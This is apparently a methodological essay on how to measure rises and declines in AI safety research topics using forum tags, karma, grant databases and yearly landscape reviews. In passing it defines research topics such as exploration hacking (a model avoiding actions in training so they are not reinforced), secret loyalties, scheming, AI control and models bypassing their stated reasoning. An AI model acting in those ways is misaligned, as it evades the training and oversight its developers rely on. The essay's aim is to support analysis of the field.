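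Moderators make sure that nearly every post has at least one of seven broad "core tags", which include AI, Rationality and World Modeling. After a surge of AI posts in 2022, the LessWrong team started using a language model to apply core tags to new posts, through an account called TagWrong. In *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)*, the team explained that it couldn't easily do the same for other tags because volunteers had applied most of them too inconsistently for the model to learn from. A missing tag could mean either that somebody had rejected it or that nobody had considered it.

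Counts for the core tags are therefore fairly complete, but counts for alignment topics such as interpretability depend on volunteers. The most recent months are likely to be the least complete, since people may tag a post long after it appears. This could make a topic seem to decline at the end of every graph, much as citation curves do. Counting the same months again a year later would show how large this effect is.

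Tags can also appear well after the work they describe. In one editing session at Christmas, an editor at LessWrong added many tags to the site's main page of concepts, including Deceptive Alignment, Eliciting Latent Knowledge and Shard Theory. Volunteers who choose tags from that page were probably less likely to use these tags before then.

### What the totals show

LessWrong publishes a running total of posts for each tag. The table compares some of these totals, as of 22 August 2026, with the number of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers counted in the forum post on machine learning research.

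| Topic | LessWrong posts with the tag | Papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1,493 | 657 |
| Governance | 1,132 | 26 |
| AI control | 771 | 9 |
| Evaluations | 444 | 55 (dangerous capabilities only) |
| Agent foundations | 345 | 27 |
| RLHF | 125 | 457 (all alignment training) |
| Scalable oversight | 59 | 164 |
| Red-teaming | no such tag | 286 |

A forum post may be a few paragraphs long, so the proportions within each column are more informative than a comparison of counts between columns. LessWrong has about one post on AI control for every two on interpretability, whereas the conferences have one paper on AI control for every 73 on interpretability.

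Some of the small totals are misleading because posts on the same topic can be filed under other tags. Scalable Oversight has 59 posts, but Debate has 150, Iterated Amplification has 72 (building a stronger overseer out of many calls to a weaker one) and Factored Cognition has 40 (splitting a hard question into easier ones). A post can have several of these tags, so between 150 and 321 posts have at least one of them. The "AI Alignment" tag has only eight posts because people use AI Risk, which has 1,572, or more specific tags instead.

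The total number of posts with a tag can't show when a topic rose or fell. Nor can the difference between an old total and a new one, because volunteers may have tagged older posts in between. In July 2020, for example, LessWrong had 81 posts tagged as anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist. By August 2026 it had 309. Some of the 228 additions may be posts from before 2020 that nobody had tagged yet. Measuring the trend requires the publication date of every post with the tag.

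### The AI surge of 2022

Monthly counts for the core tags exist up to 2022. In 2021, no core tag was on more than 30% of LessWrong's posts. The number of AI posts rose sharply in April 2022 and stayed high, while most other core tags continued at about their previous rate. Rationality's share of posts therefore fell, although its number of posts did not.

That spring Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the site, published two very pessimistic posts about AI. Google and OpenAI presented PaLM and DALL-E 2, which were unusually good at generating text and images respectively. Programmes that train alignment researchers were also beginning to produce full-time researchers. Each of these could help explain the surge. New researchers would produce more research, but a reader alarmed by Yudkowsky's posts might write one post about the future and then stop. The AI tag covers both kinds of writing, along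 with forecasts and politics, so the surge is weak evidence about any particular alignment topic.

AI's share has almost certainly grown since. In August 2026, the totals for the seven core tags add up to 46,716, including 20,017 for AI. Some posts have more than one core tag, so fewer than 46,716 posts have any, and AI must be on at least 43% of them. That figure includes all the years before the surge, so the share for recent years is probably much higher.

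### The same questions on the EA Forum

The EA Forum lets people download its posts in bulk, which has made it easier to study. AI safety posts became more common there from about autumn 2021, and AI safety was the most frequent topic by March 2023. The share of posts on global health had also grown slowly since 2014, although many people believed that AI had driven out the effective altruism movement's original interest in the subject. During 2023 that share rose from about 10% to 15%, and the share on animal welfare rose from 8% to 14%. Part of the 2023 rise may have been a return to normal, because the forum was full of posts about the movement itself at the start of the year, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

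In the same data, the topic "AI risk" peaked in mid-2022, and "AI safety" then replaced it. Anyone who tracked only "AI risk" would have wrongly concluded that interest in the dangers of AI was declining, when it was starting to grow rapidly.

Grouping tags into broad categories can hide changes too. In one analysis that grouped the EA Forum's tags by the site's own categories, the mix of subjects hardly seemed to change from year to year. But those categories separate catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, from long-term risks, and many readers would have combined the two.

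### More tags on every post

The average EA Forum post had 1.6 topics in September 2014 and 3.9 in June 2023, about 2.4 times as many. Even if people had kept writing about the same things, a typical topic that was on 10% of posts at the start would be on about 24% at the end.

One remedy is to divide by the number of tags instead of the number of posts. For 1,000 posts in each period, the calculation is:

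- 2014: 100 posts with the tag, out of 1,600 tags in all, or 6.25%.
- 2023: 244 posts with the tag, out of 3,900 tags in all, or 6.25%.

The false rise disappears only because the example assumes that every topic gained tags at the same rate. In practice, a broad tag already on most of the relevant posts has little room to grow, while a new tag starts from zero. Many of the forum's early posts have no topic tag, so neither calculation counts their subjects.

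Tag counts also depend on the rules for tagging. Under a draft guideline on the EA Forum, a tag is justified if its topic is the main subject of at least one paragraph or about five sentences, including in the comments, so a long post with many comments could get half a dozen tags. Even so, people leave many posts untagged, as a user complained in *Please tag your posts*.

To avoid tags, Brooks collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, grouped the posts by content into 2, 5, 12, 30 and 60 clusters, and built a tool that plots how often any keyword appears. He found few notable trends beyond a rise in words such as "soil", "mites" and "nematode", which he attributed to people concerned about animal suffering becoming more vocal. In July 2025, "nematode" was a more common keyword than "existential risk". A few prolific writers could have caused this, since one user had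 written 1,134 comments in the data, and the forum as a whole is unlikely to have cared more about nematodes than about human extinction. Counting how many different authors used each word would show whether a few writers accounted for the difference.

### Karma thresholds

Analysts often exclude posts with low karma to avoid counting those that readers thought worthless. On LessWrong in 2022, raising the karma threshold increased AI's share of the remaining posts. This may mean that AI posts were better than average, or that the site had attracted more readers who wanted them, in which case the filtered share partly reflects the audience.

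Thresholds also favour newer posts. According to the 2020 call for volunteers, an upvote on the old site was worth one point, but by 2020 an ordinary upvote from most long-standing users was worth two, and a strong upvote was worth more. LessWrong hadn't recalculated the old scores. A post with 15 upvotes would have scored 15 in the early years and 30 in 2020, so a threshold of 25 would include only the newer post. A topic with the same number of equally popular posts in both periods would therefore seem to have grown. The staff member who described the problem thought that 25 points on an old post was equivalent to about 50 on a modern one.

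The site's design also affects karma. After the surge, LessWrong began to rank posts on rationality and world modelling as if they had ten extra points, unless a reader had chosen other settings, so more people would see these posts and could vote for them. An analyst who uses a karma threshold should therefore also report the count without one, and compare topics only within the same year.

### Machine-written posts

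In 2025, LessWrong's moderators began receiving many posts from new users who believed they had discovered an emerging mind while talking to a chatbot. The moderators counted about eight such users a day, up from fewer than one. They rejected most of these posts, which has a large effect on the totals. If the site otherwise published 600 posts a month, half of them about AI, accepting eight more a day would add about 240 and raise AI's share from 50% to 64%. Research on machine consciousness would also appear to have grown suddenly.

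By 2026 many of the submissions looked more like research. In a typical one, the writer had used a chatbot to run experiments on a model's internals. The moderators sometimes disagreed about whether the work was genuine, so the number of interpretability posts from newcomers depends partly on how strict the moderators are.

The rules now affect established users too. LessWrong at first banned machine-written text only for newcomers and asked others to edit it heavily. By March 2026, it required everyone to put such text in marked blocks and had decided to automatically reject posts that scored too high on a detection program, with a stricter limit than before. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who dictates drafts and has a language model tidy them, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his most popular posts. He wrote that if it had applied at the time, he would have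 broken it or published on a personal blog instead. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, but other writers may not have asked.

Since July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) has automatically labelled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written and left readers to decide whether to read them. A post that LessWrong rejects could therefore still appear in EA Forum counts, and a difference between the two sites' trends in 2026 may come from their policies.

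### Would two readers count the same posts?

Reading the posts avoids the problem of missing tags, but people disagree about what belongs to a topic. In a discussion of how much attention LessWrong gave AI policy, one user went through about 33 recent posts with the AI tag. He judged that 34% were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be. A second user looked at the titles of the same posts and put the figure at 12–15%.

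Both users judged the same posts, so chance can't explain the gap. The first user counted any post with a bearing on policy, such as a news analysis that usually discusses it, while the second counted only posts directly about policy. For comparison, the AI Governance tag has 1,132 posts, about 6% of all posts tagged AI. That figure covers the site's whole history, so governance may have become more common, but volunteers have probably also failed to tag many posts.

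Either reader's definition would work for measuring a trend if the same person applied it to every year. Comparing one person's reading of this year's posts with tags that other people applied to posts from 2021 could be misleading.

### When a tag's posts become rarer

If a tag has fewer posts than before, even after allowing for late tagging and changes in moderation, researchers may have given up the topic, or they may have started writing for arXiv, a company blog or social media instead. After the surge of 2022, some LessWrong readers complained that there was too much about AI to keep up with and said they visited less often as a result, which gives researchers who write for those readers less reason to post there.

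The best way to check whether people who stopped posting under a tag have also stopped working on the topic is to look up their later work. For example, if 30 people wrote posts under a tag in one year and only 15 of them did so two years later, the other 15 might include nine who have published papers or company reports on the same topic, four who have moved to another topic and two who have published nothing. The number of these people posting under the tag would have fallen by half, but at most six of the 30, or 20%, would have stopped working on the topic. The check takes an afternoon for a small tag. It works less well for people who join companies that publish little, or who now share their ideas only in short messages on social media.

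The number of LessWrong posts on a topic may stay the same even if most of the writing and discussion moves to other sites. Authors sometimes post links on LessWrong to work they have published elsewhere, and each link counts as a post.

Comments give an earlier sign of fading interest than posts do. In a later count of EA Forum posts, global health kept a steady share of about one in twenty. The figures for 2023 were two to three times as high, so the two counts must have defined the topic differently. But the average number of comments on these posts fell from more than six in December 2022 to two. Some of this drop came from a decline in commenting across the whole forum during 2023. Comparing each topic's comments with the forum's average would separate a decline in that topic from the general one.

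### What forums record and papers don't

Forum tags can capture new ideas when only a few posts discuss them. LessWrong's rule of thumb is that a tag needs three good posts, preferably by at least two authors, whereas ETO breaks up any cluster with fewer than 50 articles. By August 2026, LessWrong had seven posts tagged secret loyalties (a model covertly serving someone other than its apparent users) and eight tagged exploration hacking (a model avoiding certain actions in training so that the training can't reinforce them). Most ideas this small will probably come to nothing, so the first few posts under a tag are poor evidence of a boom.

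Criticism is also easier to find, because it often appears directly below the post it concerns. This helps in judging whether a topic has lost esteem, but the most prominent criticism isn't necessarily representative. In one analysis of the EA Forum, posts criticising effective altruism had the highest average numbers of upvotes and comments, while detailed posts on particular causes had some of the lowest, so reading only the most popular posts would give too negative a picture.

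The most useful forum posts are those in which researchers say that they have stopped a project and explain why, as they sometimes do. LessWrong has 233 posts tagged Postmortems & Retrospectives and 66 tagged Organization Updates, although these cover every subject on the site. A post explaining why a project ended is better evidence than any decline in a graph, because it can show whether the work failed, was finished or was handed to someone else, but it is conclusive only for that project. The lack of such a post is much weaker evidence that a project is still going, because researchers announce new projects to attract colleagues and money but gain little from announcing that they have quit.

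## Grant records

Most researchers need money to keep working on a topic, and several funders publish their grants. If grants for a topic fall, the topic has declined in at least one sense. But it is hard to tell which topic each grant was for.

### What a record contains

Analysts rely mainly on the records of three philanthropic funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, describes these three alongside newer funders. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is by far the largest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, usually between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals and new projects.

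A 2025 copy of the grants database of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, lists each grant's title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but not its topic. The focus area *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* includes grants ranging from a red-teaming bootcamp to work on export controls for AI chips.

Of the 24 grants on that page with a stated amount, five were for general support or operating costs, and these made up $10.8 million of the $27.9 million total (39%). The recipient can spend this money on any of its work, so an analyst has to guess the topic from what the recipient was doing at the time. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for "operating expenses". According to the grant's description, Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to study how training data shapes a model's behaviour. Analysts might disagree about whether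 to classify this as interpretability or theory.

Some alignment grants are also filed outside the AI focus area. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $2,381,609 for MATS, a programme that trains researchers in alignment, interpretability and governance. The funder filed this grant under "capacity building", so a search of the AI focus area would miss it.

A detailed description doesn't always show which topic a grant belongs to. According to the University of Maryland's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026), Coefficient Giving gave Wiegreffe $270,000 to test whether future models might learn to bypass the step in which they explain their reasoning. This grant could be counted under interpretability, monitoring or evaluations. The LTFF paid $40,680 towards a student's tuition, and Zhang's *Long-Term Future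 Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* describes the student's subject as technical safety research that helps AI governance. Splitting such a grant between two topics is reasonable, but counting it in full under both would inflate the total.

### Seventy-nine grants

The genealogy of AI safety includes an attempt to sort grants from many funders by topic. It itemises 79 grants up to mid-2026, totalling $763.6 million.

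| Type of funder | Amount | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | $415.4 million | Open Philanthropy ($176.8 million), SFF ($144.0 million) |
| Government | $339.0 million | UK AI Security Institute ($159.0 million), the British research agency ARIA ($74.0 million) |
| Company-backed | $9.2 million | AI Safety Fund |

Nearly all funding was philanthropic until 2020. Government funding grew rapidly from 2023 and, according to the genealogy, overtook philanthropic funding at about that time.

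This conclusion is doubtful, because many government entries are announced budgets. Canada's $36.5 million covers five years and Australia's $19.7 million covers four. The British figure consists of £100 million for the institute's predecessor and about £27 million for the Alignment Project, a grant programme. According to UK AISI, the £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the table counts some company money as government money.

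The philanthropic total is also far too low. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $351 million in 2025 alone to technical safety, security and field-building (training programmes and other support for the field). That is more than all the government entries combined.

The totals by topic depend heavily on a few classification decisions. Field-building is the largest topic, with $326.1 million, and evaluations have $96.7 million. Field-building includes the £100 million (about $125 million) for the British institute, although the institute is best known for testing models. Moving that money to evaluations would raise their total to $221.7 million and reduce field-building to $201.1 million.

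The genealogy's 79 grants average $9.7 million, which suggests that small grants are missing. On the database page from 2025, the median grant was about $600,000 and the largest was $5.4 million. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants in 2025, SFF made 89, and Manifund, a platform for small grants, made 234. Together, they made about seven times as many grants that year as the genealogy lists for all years.

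Some of the 79 aren't single grants. The genealogy's yearly totals for SFF from 2020 to 2025 add up, apart from rounding, to the $144 million it lists as "itemised" money from SFF. The author therefore seems to have entered each year's total as one item, so one row may cover dozens of grants on different topics.

### One funder, several totals

The genealogy records $176.8 million of itemised grants from Open Philanthropy and yearly totals that sum to about $304.5 million. The first figure covers only grants that the author entered one by one, while the second also includes grants with no entry of their own. Most of the money is in both figures, so adding them would count it twice. The itemised list is therefore missing at least $128 million.

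The LTFF's itemised grants add up to $6.4 million, but its yearly totals add up to only $3.6 million. Complete yearly totals would be at least as large as the itemised grants, so the two figures must cover different years or different kinds of grant.

The funder's own figures differ too, because they cover different parts of its work.

| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety grants in the public database by October 2024 | $28 million | – |
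| All technical safety giving | $46 million | $157 million |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million |
| Public grants from two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks | – | about $400 million |

Giving more than tripled according to the second row and doubled according to the third. Comparing the first figure for 2024 with the last figure for 2025 would give a fourteenfold rise.

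The $28 million comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, which also shows how a false decline can arise. The analysis uses the list of grants as downloaded in October 2024, excludes those for policy, and sorts the rest by topic, mostly from their titles. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of the money, largely because the funder issued a special call for proposals on benchmarks. Funding for all other topics was projected to fall 83%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $10.8 million in 2024.

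Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a figure of $46 million for 2024, $18 million more than the database, which suggests that many of the year's grants had not yet been entered. If none of the extra $18 million went to evaluations, other topics fell by 57%. If evaluations kept their 68% share, other topics fell by 76%. The decline was real in either case, unless the two sources define technical safety very differently, but it was smaller than the database indicated. It was also brief, since the total more than tripled the next year.

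The same analysis casts doubt on the genealogy's figures for evaluations. Open Philanthropy had given about $19 million for evaluations in 2024 by October, but the genealogy lists only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy across all years.

### Large grants and long grants

A single grant can create a peak in yearly funding. According to the genealogy's yearly totals, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was one general support grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, spending would have doubled to $13.2 million. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than the funder gave to technical safety in all of 2025.

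Funders often record a grant in full in the year they award it, even if the recipient spends it over several years. This may partly explain why *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent only about $9 million in 2017, even though one funder awarded nearly five times as much that year.

The funding trend for AI governance depends heavily on how multi-year grants are assigned to years. In the genealogy, yearly governance grants rise from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020 and $18.4 million in 2023, a 46-fold increase in five years. This series evidently leaves out the largest governance grant of the period, $55 million over five years to found CSET at Georgetown in 2019. Counting the full grant in 2019 would make that year the peak, and governance funding would appear to collapse afterwards. Spreading it evenly would add $11 million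 a year, so funding would rise from $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023. That is a little more than double, compared with a twelvefold rise in the original series.

### Is interpretability short of money?

The genealogy's most striking claim about money is that attention to interpretability runs 37 times ahead of its funding. The factor compares the topic's papers per dollar with the average for the field:

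factor = (topic's papers / topic's money) / (all papers / all money)

Recorded grants for interpretability total only $1.04 million, so any missing grants would have a large effect on the factor. Doubling the total would halve it.

Open Philanthropy's website shows that the genealogy's total is much too low. One grant to EleutherAI, a research nonprofit, was more than twice that total. Another, recorded in *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*, also exceeds it. Together, nine of the funder's grants come to about $6 million.

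| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Interpretability research over four years | $2,642,273 |
| Northeastern University | Interpreting large language models | $1,095,017 |
| Harvard University | Interpretability, controllability and safety | $1,000,000 |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Research, course materials and mentoring | $737,000 |
| Leap Labs | Interpretability methods that suit any model | $230,000 |
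| Northeastern University | A postdoctoral position in mechanistic interpretability | $116,072 |
| FAR AI | A more interpretable design for language models | $100,000 |
| Neel Nanda | Independent interpretability research | $70,000 |
| FAR AI | Interpretability research | $50,000 |
| Total | | $6,040,362 |

With $6.04 million, the factor falls from 37 to about 6. Adding the grant to Timaeus would lower it to 5, and arguably it should be added, because the genealogy counts papers on singular learning theory as interpretability papers. These grants come from only one funder. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation, has since offered between $300,000 and $1 million per award for interpretability research, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, so one of its awards could nearly equal the genealogy's whole figure.

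Other topics are missing grants too, which raises the factor again. If the recorded funding for the whole field is too low by the same proportion as Open Philanthropy's itemised grants (304.5/176.8, or 1.7 times), the factor for interpretability would be about 11. Interpretability may therefore produce many more papers per grant dollar than the average topic, but 37 times as many is not credible.

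Even a correct factor wouldn't show that interpretability lacks money, because grants pay for only part of the work. The genealogy lists venture capital separately, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Adding all the venture capital in its data to the grants would bring the factor close to 1, but would overstate research funding because investors also expect products.

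Neither figure includes AI companies' own research budgets. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power over four years to its Superalignment team, which worked on scalable oversight. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Grant databases would not include either event, though both probably mattered more to the topic than most grants.

### Funders that authors thank

Papers can also link money to topics, because authors usually thank their funders. In the forum post on machine learning research, the compilers found credits to Open Philanthropy in 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they could get. They found credits to the LTFF in 10 and to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also makes grants, in 8.

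This method largely avoids the problem of general support, since each paper has a topic even if the grant that funded it doesn't. The post gives only the overall number, but sorting the 120 papers by topic would show what Open Philanthropy's money produced, and comparing years would show whether that changed.

Acknowledgements miss indirect funding. MATS was the lead organisation on 48 of the safety papers, and some of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, but a MATS researcher may thank only MATS. If none of these 48 papers credited Open Philanthropy, the number of papers with its support could be as high as 168. Open Philanthropy has also changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Unless the compilers search for both names, future counts will make the largest funder in the field appear to have stopped supporting research.

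The post's data also show how much work company salaries pay for. Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74, and Anthropic researchers 51.

### What a funder asks for

Calls for proposals show which topics a funder wants to support, even before it awards any grants. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas in five groups, and marked those the funder favoured and those where it would set a high bar.

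| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and stress-testing models | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour, such as pretending to be aligned | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models more transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Principled theories of model behaviour | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches, including conceptual research | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Transparency, which includes most of the interpretability work, has the most areas but only one favourite, using interpretability for realistic tasks. The funder chose it because it thought practical applications had so far been limited. It also wanted methods other than sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied approach. The funder was therefore still interested in interpretability but had become more selective about it, and a yearly total for the topic would not show that change.

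The list of 21 areas is weaker evidence about which topics deserve money. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it favoured areas its evaluators knew and that its priorities would probably change. Agent foundations, for instance, is not on the list, and that could be because nobody on the staff had worked on it.

Such a list can also cause the trend it seems to describe. Open Philanthropy advised applicants with several ideas to avoid the areas with a high bar. Fewer people would apply in those areas, so a later count of grants would show little activity there even if researchers' interests hadn't changed.

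A lack of grants doesn't prove that funders have lost interest. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they would like to support. Counting applications by topic would help distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of applicants. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round and chose 60 grantees, so a breakdown of the applications by topic would be much better evidence of researchers' interests than the list of grantees.

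### Does money lead or follow?

If funding changed before research did, a rise in grants would predict a rise in papers, and a cut would be an early sign of decline. The genealogy shows grants for AI control from 2021, well before papers on the topic became common, but these went to Redwood Research, which started that year and had a formal research agenda on AI control only by 2023. The author appears to have labelled the early grants with the topic for which Redwood later became known, so nobody could have used them at the time to predict the rise of AI control.

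MATS is a better example. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS, whose first cohort had five fellows. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now takes around 100 scholars at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The money clearly came first here, but it paid to train people, who then chose among many topics.

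For established topics, funding seems more often to follow research. Coefficient Giving said it made its 2025 request because better AI models had made safety experiments more practical, and the main obstacles were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful approaches. The descriptions of individual grants fit this pattern. For example, both grants to Northeastern were for a laboratory that Open Philanthropy had already supported in 2022.

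The totals don't suggest that grants drove the boom in papers either. Open Philanthropy's yearly grants for technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and were $46 million in 2024. Over the same period, safety papers at the three largest machine learning conferences rose from 31 to 370 a year. Some of the later papers must have come from earlier grants, since research takes time. But authors credited Open Philanthropy in only about 5% of safety papers, so its direct grants can't account for most of the growth, even allowing for a long delay.

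A fairer test would follow individual recipients. For each grant with a clear topic, an analyst could count the recipient's papers on that topic in the two years before and the two years after the award. If most recipients had already published on the topic, the funder was expanding existing work; otherwise, the money probably drew them to the topic. Grants to new organisations would need a separate count, because a new organisation has no earlier papers even if its founders have many.

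### When a funder leaves

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a funder's exit. It ended when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. It had made $18.7 million in named grants to AI safety in about six months, and some recipients later had to return money. It had pledged about $160 million at its launch, so counting pledges as grants would greatly overstate both its support and the loss.

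Other funders replaced part of the money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five new grantmakers in 2023. Four of them had together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million for that year, though not all of this was for AI safety and some may not have been new money.

Research output grew after the fund collapsed. The genealogy's deduplicated count of safety preprints more than doubled in 2023. Some of those papers may have been nearly finished before the collapse, but the count more than doubled again in 2024.

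Redwood's case shows that a loss of funding can be a poor measure of interest in a topic. Redwood received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy and $6.6 million from FTX in 2022, then $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Its recorded income from the two funders fell by 69%, yet AI control later became one of the most discussed alignment topics on LessWrong. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

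A funder's exit does more damage to a topic when its researchers depend on that funder alone and have no company or university to employ them. To measure the damage, an analyst would have to look up each recipient's other income and later work, because grants may move to a different fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for example, gave only about $3 million in 2025 and was in transition by mid-2026. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund now offers grants of similar size for new AI projects, so a chart of LTFF grants alone could show a collapse in support for independent researchers even if the same people were still getting money.

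## Yearly reviews of the research landscape

A few people have read the work across the whole field, asked the researchers about it, and published the results as landscape reviews, most of them yearly. These reviews can show who leads a topic, why those people expect it to help, and when they stopped working on it, which can't be learned from counts of papers, posts and grants.

### Larks's reviews, 2016–2021

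The best-known early series was by Larks, a pseudonymous author who published a review every December from 2016 to 2021. Larks wrote mainly for donors, so most of the material was arranged by organisation, with a summary of what each one had published that year and how much money it had. This helps donors compare charities but makes topics hard to follow. Work on one topic at four organisations appears in four places, and if one organisation closes, a reader can't easily tell whether work on the topic ended too.

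Larks stopped writing yearly reviews after 2021. Gavin Leech and a co-author began a new series in 2023, complaining that most existing overviews of the field were too old to be useful guides.

### The Shallow reviews

Leech's series is arranged by topic. It covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended effects, and leaves out policy, strategy and misuse. A group that moves from technical research to policy therefore drops out of the reviews, even if it is still active. The compilers call the reviews shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spend little time on each.

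| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to work | about 200 | about 300 | about 800 |
| Time per entry | not stated | about 1 hour | about 2 hours |
| Where the compilers looked | Work they had heard of, public documents, private letters | The 2023 list, Alignment Forum posts, arXiv, conferences | Over 3,000 links from arXiv, forums, reading lists and social media |
| Rule for including a topic | At least one person recently worked on it | "Vibes": whether it seemed relevant | Relevance, as judged by a language model and then by people |
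| Funding figures | Yes | Yes | No |

For *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, the compilers worked in five steps:

1. They collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and all LessWrong posts tagged AI. They added links from other people's reading lists, conferences and Twitter.
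2. A language model removed irrelevant links and gave the rest a provisional topic.
3. The compilers found that the model had systematically missed things, so they went through the links that had passed a cautious filter and reclassified them by hand.
4. They divided about 70 topics among the team. At two hours each, the entries took about 140 hours.
5. Ten friends read the draft of about 80 pages, and the compilers then asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

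According to the *Methodology* page, the compilers also asked a language model to build a list of topics from the papers, but weren't happy with the result, so they started from the previous year's list instead. This keeps the reviews comparable, but it probably also makes old topics more likely to stay on the list and new ones easier to miss.

The number of links quadrupled in two years, but this is a poor measure of how fast the field grew. The compilers estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year, which would have turned 300 links in 2024 into 360 in 2025. Even if the field had grown by 74%, as the genealogy's count of safety preprints did, the list would have reached only about 520 links. A wider search must account for much of the remaining increase, and the compilers acknowledge that they looked harder.

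### Who leads a topic, and why

A typical entry lists some of the people involved, the funders, the year's publications and any published criticism. It also gives a "theory of change", a short account of how the work is supposed to make AI safer.

The names in an entry can show a topic spreading from one group to others. In 2023 the entry for AI control was titled "Redwood: control evaluations". It listed three people and included a guess that about ten worked on it. The 2025 entry did not have Redwood in its title, and it also listed UK AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 22 publications. Conference proceedings would not have shown this spread because they contain very few papers on control.

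Names also help to distinguish a topic from the team working on it. After OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, a reader of the 2024 review objected that the compilers had described the work as continuing. The reader said that the team's leaders had left and that there had been no visible progress from OpenAI towards the team's goal of building an automated alignment researcher. One of the compilers replied that the flagship team was gone but the research was continuing elsewhere in the community. Both were probably right. The 2025 review found no named successor to the team at OpenAI, but it has a heading for weak-to-strong generalisation, one of the team's main ideas, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

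The theory of change is less reliable when nobody has stated it. The largest topic in all three reviews is the ordinary training of models to give better answers, including RLHF. Leech wrote in 2023 that he hadn't seen any of the companies involved state the reasoning he gave for it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) labels this reasoning "imputed", meaning the compilers reconstructed it themselves.

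### Staffing estimates

The reviews estimate staff in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on a topic count as one.

| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of models to behave well | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | over 500 |
| Capability evaluations | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ |
| Red-teaming | unknown | 10–50 | 100+ |

The number of people working on the topic in the first row may not have fallen at all, even though it appears to halve. The figure "over 500" is only a lower limit, and the compilers add that it holds "in some sense". The rise in red-teaming is more believable because the ranges don't overlap and conference papers on the topic were also increasing.

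Most of the ranges are too wide to show a change of less than about half. Alex Altair, whose small theory group had an estimate of 1–10 in 2024, replied that the true average was 2. If his group had grown to 8, the estimate would have been the same. Another researcher suggested 4–8 for work on causal models of agents, depending on how one counts PhD students who work on it part-time.

The estimates are even less reliable when added together. Besides capability evaluations and red-teaming, the 2025 review has ten headings for other kinds of evaluation. Their ranges add up to between 161 and 490 people, with some people counted more than once. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, for example, is named under capability evaluations, situational awareness (whether a model can detect that it is being tested) and scheming.

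### Headings that changed

Leech's 2023 review divided most topics among understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve alignment, and theory. The 2024 review added "safety by design". The 2025 review mainly divided work into black-box research, which studies a model's behaviour, and white-box research, which studies its internals. It also gave evaluations their own section because they had grown so much.

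| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosaic alignment | Iterative alignment | Iterative alignment, with parts for different stages of training | Renamed, then split |
| Open Agency Architecture; Provably safe systems | Guaranteed safe AI | Guaranteed-safe AI | Merged |
| Timaeus: Developmental interpretability | The same | Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability | Widened beyond one organisation |
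| Social-instinct AGI | Missing, then restored | Brainlike-AGI safety | Renamed |
| Shard theory | Descendants of shard theory | – | Removed |
| Cyborgism | Cyborgism | – | Removed |
| – | – | Emergent misalignment | New |

The compilers renamed prosaic alignment because they thought a topic's name should be one its own researchers would accept, not because the research had changed. The merger was more substantial. Both of the 2023 topics aimed to let an AI system act only when it could prove the action was safe, and the 2025 entry reuses phrases from both of their entries.

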